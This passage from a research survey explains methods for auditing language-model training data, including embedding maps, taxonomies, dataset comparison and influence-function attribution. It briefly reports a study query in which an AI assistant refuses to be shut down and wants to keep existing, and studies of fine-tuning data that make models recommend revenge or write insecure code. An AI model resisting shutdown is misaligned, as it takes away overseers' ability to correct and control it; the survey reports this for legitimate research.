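even if they are spread perfectly evenly. For the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, the figure is about 390. Every map of a web corpus therefore shows a sample or merges many documents into one patch of colour. Overlapping dots cause trouble much earlier. *scBubbletree*, which describes a tool for biologists, reports that they already made a map of 1.3 million cells hard to read.

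A map of 4 million documents from a corpus of a billion shows one in 250. If 1,000 documents in the corpus share some harmful content, about four of them will appear on the map. An auditor might notice four dots if they were far from everything else, but the programs that draw the maps are bad at showing such outliers.

### What flattening distorts

To see why, it helps to know what t-SNE tries to preserve. For documents i and j with embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, it first calculates how strongly j counts as a neighbour of i:

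p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers all documents other than i. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each document, so that every document has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It combines the values for both directions into one score p for each pair and calculates a similar score q from the positions of the dots. It then moves the dots to make Σ p log(p/q) as small as it can. UMAP uses different formulas but is also designed to keep neighbours together.

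σᵢ is larger where documents are sparse and smaller where they are crowded, so a loose group and a tight one can take up similar areas on the map. A cluster's area is therefore a poor guide to how varied its documents are.

The gaps between clusters can mislead even more. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In t-SNE's similarity formula, the constant becomes a factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose documents in the same group are a distance of 1 apart and documents in different groups are 10 apart. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters for both datasets. Starting from real measurements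 of 2,638 cells, the team created data with much weaker clusters that produced a nearly indistinguishable map.

They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, however unusual it is. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. In another test, adding a single point in the middle of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the map. The proofs apply only to t-SNE, and the altered datasets keep the order of each point's neighbours, so a map can still correctly show which documents resemble each other most.

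Biologists use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and they disagree about how well the maps preserve neighbours in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. Their figures imply that, on average, fewer than 14 of the 30 were the same. They also calculated that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions, and concluded that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive for exploration.

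Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, accept that the distances are wrong and that fewer than 40% of cells' ten nearest neighbours stay the same on the map. But a cell's neighbours on the map correctly indicated its type over 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% on a map that forced the cells into the shape of an elephant. Most of the cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured the maps, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

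For an auditor, the reply is more convincing than the attack, because someone who opens a few neighbouring dots wants documents of the same kind, not necessarily the exact nearest ones. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a map of data analyses, sensibly advises readers to trust closeness, treat points that are far apart only as unrelated, and ignore absolute position. But it overstates how reliable the local neighbourhoods are, given how many neighbours changed in both studies of cells. People also don't always follow such rules. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them.

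The distortions also affect the cluster labels. Embedding Atlas finds clusters from the density of dots on the finished map, so a cluster created by the distortion gets its own label and looks like a real finding. An auditor can check whether a cluster is real by clustering the original embeddings, and can measure its size by counting its documents instead of judging by its area on the map.

### Sorting documents into categories

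A map can also hide a problem because its embeddings mostly capture what documents are about. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using ordinary embeddings, and the groups were about time, money and counting objects. Differences in reasoning didn't show up, even with embeddings that accept an instruction to group by reasoning style.

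A taxonomy shows such properties by labelling every document from a fixed list. It can also cover far more documents than a map, because it produces counts instead of dots. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on a small labelled set and ran them on more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects.

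By combining labels, the team found that documents on sensitive subjects such as war and protest had the third-highest share of good writing among all subjects, because most were news reports. The classifiers also often rated these documents as toxic. A filter that deletes text rated toxic would therefore remove a lot of good journalism, which the team suggests is why earlier toxicity filters made models less accurate.

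WebOrganizer, a widely used taxonomy from 2025, labels web pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or personal blog. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tests whether labels like these show where a corpus contains storytelling. It studies Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens.

The team first broke storytelling down into eleven features, such as whether events appear through a character's eyes, how much conflict there is and how firmly the text is set in a time and place. People rated 400 short passages for these features. A language model, whose ratings agreed reasonably well with theirs, then rated 25,000 more, which the team used to train two small classifiers. They ran the classifiers on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. Reddit posts and old books scored high on characters' viewpoints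 and conflict but low on setting in time, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern.

On average, documents within a category varied almost as much as those in the whole collection. The standard deviation within a source averaged 0.96 of the overall standard deviation, and within a format 0.89. Squaring these ratios suggests that source explains roughly 8% of the variance and format 21%. In creative writing, where a developer would look for stories, the spread was slightly larger than in the whole collection. A developer who adds more documents from one source to get more of some quality may therefore get much less of it than expected.

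The team selected passages that looked like stories, so the study can't show how much of Dolma is narrative. It also doesn't test how narrative content affects a model. People had to choose all eleven features in advance, so a taxonomy like this is little help with problems nobody has thought to define.

### Describing differences in words

Another approach is to compare datasets and have a program describe the differences in words. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had a model caption the images in three large collections, then used topic models and language models to summarise the captions. YFCC, a set of photographs from Flickr, had many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp, which comes from Common Crawl, had many digital graphics.

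For text, a language model can compare pairs of documents and propose differences, but this gets expensive, and small differences are easy to miss. Jiang and colleagues instead use sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues had used to inspect the model itself. Here the model only processes the text. Each document goes through Llama 3.3 70B, and an autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features are active anywhere in it. To compare two datasets, the program counts how many documents in each dataset activate each feature, then lists the features with the largest differences.

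The team tested this on film descriptions of known genres and on answers written in known tones. They scored each result 1 if it matched the real difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The top results averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. In comparisons of real chatbots' answers, the method found larger differences than a language model did, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. The method found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

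The features can also reveal spurious correlations within a single dataset. For features i and j, the program calculates

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of documents with feature i and p(i, j) the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose 5 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all the Croatian ones are among those 20. The score is then about 0.74. The program keeps pairs with high scores whose labels have different meanings, since nobody needs to hear that "dog" goes with "pet".

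Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the combinations. A language model given all the texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

The method's most useful result came from real data, a set of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the open model Tulu-3. Mathematical prompts with lists were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The team read the examples and found that many answers ended with "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. The model was especially likely to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes did so in programming questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built on the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from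 a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples.

The phrase is harmless, but the method found it without anyone naming the cue, the behaviour or even the subject in advance. The language model the team used for comparison missed it.

People still have to do much of the work, because there are nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, and two features that each occur in only one document get a perfect score if it is the same document. The autoencoder can detect only what it has features for. Its makers had removed many features for harmful content, which is a serious gap for an auditor looking for it. The version the team used accepts only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and processing text with a model this large takes more computation than producing ordinary embeddings.

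### Models that read samples

A simpler option is to ask a language model to read documents and list their flaws. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* for 672 billion tokens of academic web text, divided into eight categories. In each round, one model read 100 documents and listed problems, such as broken equations and citations. A second model wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them to a sample and a fourth judged the results. After 30 rounds per category, the team used the best instructions to clean the whole collection, which left 504 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher on average across 18 benchmarks than one trained on the original.

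The benchmark gain shows that the models found real faults. But their task was to find noise, and none of the 18 benchmarks tests for social bias. The first model read about 3,000 documents per category, so it had a 5% chance of never reading an example of a fault that occurs in one document in 1,000. Like Petri's judge, which reads one transcript at a time, such a model can also miss a bias that is visible only across many documents, such as every professor in a corpus being a man.

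### Telling datasets apart

If several large, varied corpora each represented the web as a whole, as their developers might hope, a classifier shouldn't be able to tell which one a document came from. Two researchers introduced this test for images in 2011 as "Name That Dataset", and Dack and Dai's experiment with X-ray collections is a medical version.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern collections. They trained a network on a million images from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they drew all the "datasets" from a single collection, the network could only memorise its training images, so it must have found genuine differences between the original three.

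They could still be trivial, however. Zeng and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Areas coloured by type of object | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

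Even the average colour helps classifiers tell which dataset an image came from, because YFCC's photographs are darker. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the classifiers' accuracy comes from the images' original sizes, which leave traces after resizing. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of these to DataComp.

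The three collections do differ in content, although the 84.7% overstates how much. A simple classifier identified the correct collection for 67% of images using embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained to ignore changes such as cropping and resizing. Traces of image size could have contributed to that figure, but captions contain no such traces, and Zeng and colleagues reached almost 64% with captions alone. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ little in content, because when they grouped images by their DINOv2 embeddings, the three groups matched the three collections for only 47% of images. Their result doesn't show this, since clustering picks out the largest differences among images, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller ones between collections.

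Classifiers can also easily tell text corpora apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested this on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which different teams had filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. A small model correctly identified the source of 74.8% of texts. With only C4 and FineWeb, its accuracy was 87%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72%, and a classifier that only counted words reached 63%.

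These differences affect the models trained on the corpora. Mansour and Heckel measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On RefinedWeb text, a model trained on C4 scored 46.1, while one trained on RefinedWeb scored 35.1. A model trained on a mixture of seven corpora came second on each corpus and did best on two outside tests.

The differences also carry over into what models write, which could help outsiders estimate the mix of sources in a corpus that a developer keeps secret. The researchers generated 2,048 random texts with a model trained on four known sources, then used a classifier to sort the texts by source. The resulting shares were close to the real training mixture. This is harder with chatbots because they tend to respond to a random first word by offering help.

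A high score in this test shows that a corpus differs from others, but an auditor then has to find out how, and the difference need not be a social bias. An extra line break between sentences can make a corpus easy to recognise without affecting how it portrays anyone, while two corpora that both portray nurses only as women would look identical in that respect. Mansour and Heckel originally called the differences "biases" but changed the word to "fingerprints" to avoid confusion with social bias. Liu and He illustrate the same distinction with a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but represents very little of the world.

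### Whether these tools help people

There is little evidence that exploratory tools help people find real problems. Ren and colleagues compared Embedding Atlas's features with those of its rivals and timed how fast it draws, but left a user study for later. Both sides in the dispute over cell maps measured how well the maps match the data, not how often biologists make correct discoveries with them. The Tulu-3 case is the best example of a real discovery, but the tool's own developers made that discovery.

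Researchers could test the tool directly by giving two groups of auditors the same corpus with planted flaws, letting only one group use the tool, and counting the flaws each group finds and the false alarms it raises. Such a test is worth running because, in an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps mostly failed to make people reject flawed models.

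## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Jiang and colleagues noticed an odd phrase in Tulu-3's fine-tuning data and then checked whether the model had learned it. Data attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's output and estimating which training examples contributed to it. OLMoTrace also starts from an output, but it only finds training text with matching wording, and that text may have had no effect on the model.

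### Removing an example and retraining

To measure an example's effect directly, a developer would train the model once with the example and once without it, then compare the outputs. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example in a dataset of n examples would take n extra training runs, or 3.2 billion for the documents that OLMoTrace searches. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys ways to avoid so many runs.

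Even if someone paid to retrain a model without one example, the results could be misleading. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might make the model lose the fact. Random differences between training runs can also be larger than the effect of one example.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. For a training example z and a query z′, which is the output someone wants to explain, the score is

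I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a text low probability. ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example z, a list of how much its loss would change with each of the model's weights, and ∇L(z′) is the same list for the query. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to weight changes that barely raise this average. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss if z had been left out of training, so a positive score means that z supported the output.

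A model with a single weight, θ, can illustrate this. It predicts θx for an input x, and the loss is half the squared error. Four training examples fit y = 2x exactly: (1, 2) twice, (2, 4) and (3, 6). The fifth, (5, 2), is a mistake. The total loss over all five is lowest at θ = 1.

For the mistaken example, the gradient is 5 × (5 − 2) = 15. H is the average of x², which is 40/5 = 8. The query is x = 4, with a correct answer of 8, so its gradient is 4 × (4 − 8) = −16. The score is −16 × 1/8 × 15 = −30, and dividing by five gives −6. So the formula predicts that removing the mistake would lower the query's loss from 8 to 2, but retraining without it gives a slope of 2 and a loss of zero.

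The predicted improvement has the right sign but is too small. The formula calculates the effect of making the example slightly less important, then extends that effect in a straight line. The prediction is more accurate when each example is a small part of the data. With a hundred copies of each correct example, the predicted change in slope would be within 2% of the true one.

### Approximations for large models

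H has an entry for every pair of weights. Even for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 125 million weights, H would have around 16 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate H, commonly in one of three ways.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves H out. It compares the two gradients and gives a high score if they would push the weights in the same direction. TrackStar finds the directions that dominate the gradients of the training examples and queries, and scales those directions down. Otherwise an example could score highly just because it shares a feature that nearly every query has.

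K-FAC approximates H separately for each layer. A layer's gradient combines its inputs with the error signals at its output. K-FAC treats these as independent, so it needs only one table for the inputs and another for the error signals. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the layer's full part of H would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have about 10 million in total. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the error introduced by this approximation.

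These shortcuts have made the calculation possible for very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. Each run in its speed test scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A pretraining corpus can have trillions of tokens, so scoring all of it would still take a huge amount of computation.

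The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, where any change to the weights makes the fit worse. Large networks do not meet this assumption, because they usually have many equally good settings of the weights and developers stop training before reaching the lowest point. H may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with a similar matrix and add a small constant, called damping.

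Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the repaired formula predicts how the finished model would change if it were trained a little more on the example, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs. The formula no longer predicts the result of retraining from scratch, so they expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism.

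### What the first large studies found

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about subjects like bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a crew says goodbye to the ship's computer, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

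The larger model seems to have drawn on the theme rather than the words. But nobody tested this by retraining the model without those passages, and the team could search only part of the corpus. The answer also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the calculation covered only the pretrained model. Grosse and colleagues also found that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

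Later work looked at facts, where it is easier to say which documents should matter. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, the standard keyword-search formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank its results, was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

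These results may mean that the scores are wrong, or that the model learned the fact from documents that don't state it. To tell which, researchers have to know where the model learned the fact.

### Filter, retrain, recover

To provide that knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the pattern, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then calculated influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those they had removed.

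They used four patterns of English grammar. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not:

- "There are few cars" and "There are all cars"
- "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore"
- "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?"
- "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself"

A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one. The researchers also subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the correct one. This cancels out whatever the two sentences share, such as the boy and the injury.

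The table shows the results for the largest grammar model, a GPT-2 with 356 million parameters trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The accuracy columns cover all test items, and guessing would score 50%. The last three columns give the share of the top ten that were removed sentences, using only the items that the full model passed and the filtered model failed.

| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
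|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "Himself" and similar words | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best method for every pattern, although its results ranged from 86% for "there are" to 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 found reflexives in all ten top results, but the team had removed reflexives by searching for the words themselves, so a keyword search was almost certain to find them. BM25 matched K-FAC on "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

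Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the pattern without containing it. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Such sentences may be real causes of the behaviour. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that similar filters had missed, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

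The filters also make the percentages less exact. The researchers checked two filters by hand on 100 sentences each. The filter for "which" questions found 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were real cases. Some apparent failures for this pattern may therefore be sentences the filter should have removed.

### Why facts are harder

For facts, the team used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and removed the sentences that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if it was fairly rare. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. For the model trained on the general corpus, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind.

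An auditor's search would be harder than this test. The researchers scored only five million sentences from the corpus, plus all the removed sentences for the fact in question, which made those sentences roughly 30 to 40 times as common as in the full corpus.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Other sentences used the right relation for a different place, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither name.

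Part of the low score may come from the test. Filtering lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 103 facts. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, so the filtered model must have got roughly 158 right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute these gains to interference. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can correctly answer Prague.

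But the two models also saw their training data in different orders, and the team trained each only once. With so many changes in both directions, some of the 261 losses were probably due to chance rather than to the missing sentences. In those cases, there was no responsible sentence for influence scores to identify. Training each model several times would help to separate the random losses from those caused by the missing sentences.

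The comparison with BM25 also depends on how the sentences are ranked. Subtracting the score for a wrong answer left BM25 with little more than the name of the right answer to search for, and it did worse than the influence methods on facts. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Influence rankings for facts, "there are" sentences and "which" questions changed little without the subtraction, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore". So an auditor explaining a real output would sometimes have to write a plausible alternative to compare it with.

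### How the evidence gets diluted

Keyword search did better in some earlier comparisons and worse in others, but those comparisons differed in many ways at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark that changes one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were new, the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents about them.

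They first varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact, and measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When they then added irrelevant documents in the same format as the question, TRAK's score dropped to nearly zero. The number of facts in the dataset mattered much less. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual function names.

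Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token. Once the model has learned to predict a token confidently, that token's gradient almost vanishes. The token that states the fact can then have less effect on the score than the ordinary words around it. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients are related by

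gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth as large. The researchers also scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of averaging over all its tokens.

With 50 documents per fact and the distracting documents included, a simple gradient method originally found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The new loss also improved three methods on an outside benchmark that checks the results by retraining. A result of 100% is unlikely outside the invented data, because real facts don't come with unique function names. The cause of the dilution is general, though, since a habit that a model has learned thoroughly leaves only weak gradients to trace.

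Another way around the problem is to avoid using the training examples' gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DABGO, which makes two copies of the model and trains one slightly towards the output being traced and the other slightly away from it. The training examples whose loss differs most between the copies get the highest scores.

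One study compared methods for tracing a behaviour to training examples. It took one training step on the examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the output's probability changed, in percent. It used two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on old books.

| Method | Wikipedia, top example | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
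| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Search by embedding | 43.5 | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 355.1 |

TrackStar's top ten examples were hardly better than random ones. BM25 had the best single result on Wikipedia, where a generated sentence often shares names with its source. Shared words help less on books, where the influence is more a matter of style.

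This measure probably favours DABGO, because both depend on how probabilities shift after small training steps. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the book model without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. The loss on the outputs rose most when they removed DABGO's choices. The retraining test is better evidence, but it covers only four outputs.

### Following the training run

Influence functions normally use only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods also use a record of how the model got there. They estimate how leaving an example out of step t would have shifted the weights, then follow that shift through the remaining steps:

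predicted change = ηₜ × ∇L(z′)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηₛHₛ) over all later steps s] × ∇L(z)

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrinks or stretches the shift. This version doesn't require training to have reached a lowest point.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing versions of the formula assume the simplest training procedure. Almost all modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. The researchers corrected the formula for this and compared its rankings with real retraining, each time leaving one example out of one training step.

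With GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. With a Llama model of about one billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. The method is therefore least reliable for examples from early in a long run. It also requires the developer's training log, so an outsider who has only the final weights can't use it.

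### Choosing a better target

A single output includes many details unrelated to the behaviour an auditor cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

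Their alternative replaces the query's loss with the strength of a chosen concept in the model's internal activity, such as a direction associated with malice:

I(z, concept) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where f(x) is how strongly the concept is active when the model processes x. For the revenge answer, this linked the behaviour to data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

The team tested both versions by retraining. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful or wrong, and used a language model to rate how "evil" the fine-tuned models' answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores lowered the rating more than removing those selected with ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning on only the most influential examples raised the rating. For a dataset of insecure code, it rose from about 1 with the full dataset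 to roughly ten times that.

A much faster method measures how active the concept is in each training example, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full calculation. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong mathematics solutions, whose text doesn't look malicious. But on a real collection of assistant conversations, it gave the best result of any method. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Both ratings are very low, so the improvement in safety is small.

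Kowal and colleagues have to choose the concept before they can trace it. Adebayo and colleagues' concept tests had the same limitation, so neither method helps with a flaw nobody has thought of.

Researchers can also trace a part of the model to training examples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, so if a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes "B" more likely. The researchers calculated each training example's influence on how well the head does this, using only the head's weights.

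They then reran part of the training of four small Pythia models, with up to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had hardly any effect. Many of the influential examples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX and database entries, and some were meaningless strings of repeated characters. A quality filter would probably remove much of this text.

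The heads eventually became about equally strong in all versions. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the influential examples mainly affect how fast the heads develop, while the ability itself comes from the data as a whole. Similarly, if a developer deleted the training examples that most influence an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour could still appear later in training.

### Should attribution be judged by its usefulness?

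In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about training data. A list of influential documents applies only to the training run it came from, but a general property of those documents, such as their structure or subject, could become a rule for choosing data in later runs. The researchers propose testing such rules on new data against selection methods that need less compute. Each approach would have the same total compute budget, including the compute used to find the rule. They say their position fails if the rules don't outperform the other methods. They report no experiments.

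Coalson and colleagues traced toxic outputs in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at language. The document scores had lumped toxic passages together with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When the team separated these and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

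A developer relying on document scores alone would have discarded half the corpus for a modest gain, and only an intervention exposed the problem. Matlin and colleagues add that the study doesn't show whether the same rule works on another corpus or works better than a toxicity classifier that needs little compute.

Their standard suits developers but is too narrow for auditors. An auditor may want to know why a model has a certain flaw, even if a simple classifier would select better data for the next model. For that purpose, attribution is useful if it identifies the cause. This can be checked by removing the suspected cause and retraining the model.

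### What an auditor may conclude from a high score

A high influence score is a reason to investigate an example. It doesn't prove that the output depended on that example, because the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of similar documents. It also doesn't prove that deleting the example would correct the model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn against using the scores to assign blame or to decide how much to pay the people who wrote the data.

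A low score isn't enough to rule out an example's influence, either. The search may have covered only part of the corpus, and duplicates or averaging over a long document may hide the example's effect.

An auditor should first run a keyword search for the same output, since this takes little time or compute. If the search and the influence calculation return the same documents, the influence calculation has added little. If the results differ, the auditor can look for a property shared by the highest-scoring examples, remove all the training data with that property, and retrain. A second model, trained after removing the same amount of random data, shows how much change to expect from a smaller corpus alone. Repeating both training runs with several random seeds shows how much of the change is due to chance.

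This is practical for small models. All the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, including failed runs, took 1,730 hours on single graphics processors. For a leading model, an auditor would have to retrain a much smaller one and assume that the behaviour has the same cause in both. Grosse and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

The auditor also needs the model's weights and training data, which outsiders have only for open models such as OLMo. A developer with full access may have easier options. For example, OpenAI traced its models' use of the word "goblin" to a reward by comparing answers with and without the word.

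None of these retraining tests involved a social bias, such as lower ratings for job applicants with certain names. A model probably learns such a bias from very many documents, each contributing a little. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that influence scores would work poorly for these biases, since TRAK and EK-FAC both became less accurate when only 50 documents taught the same fact.

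## When harmful effects come from data that look harmless

Auditors of training data usually assume that a person or a classifier can recognise a harmful example by its content. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption by training models on data that pass such checks and measuring how the models change.

### Preferences carried by numbers

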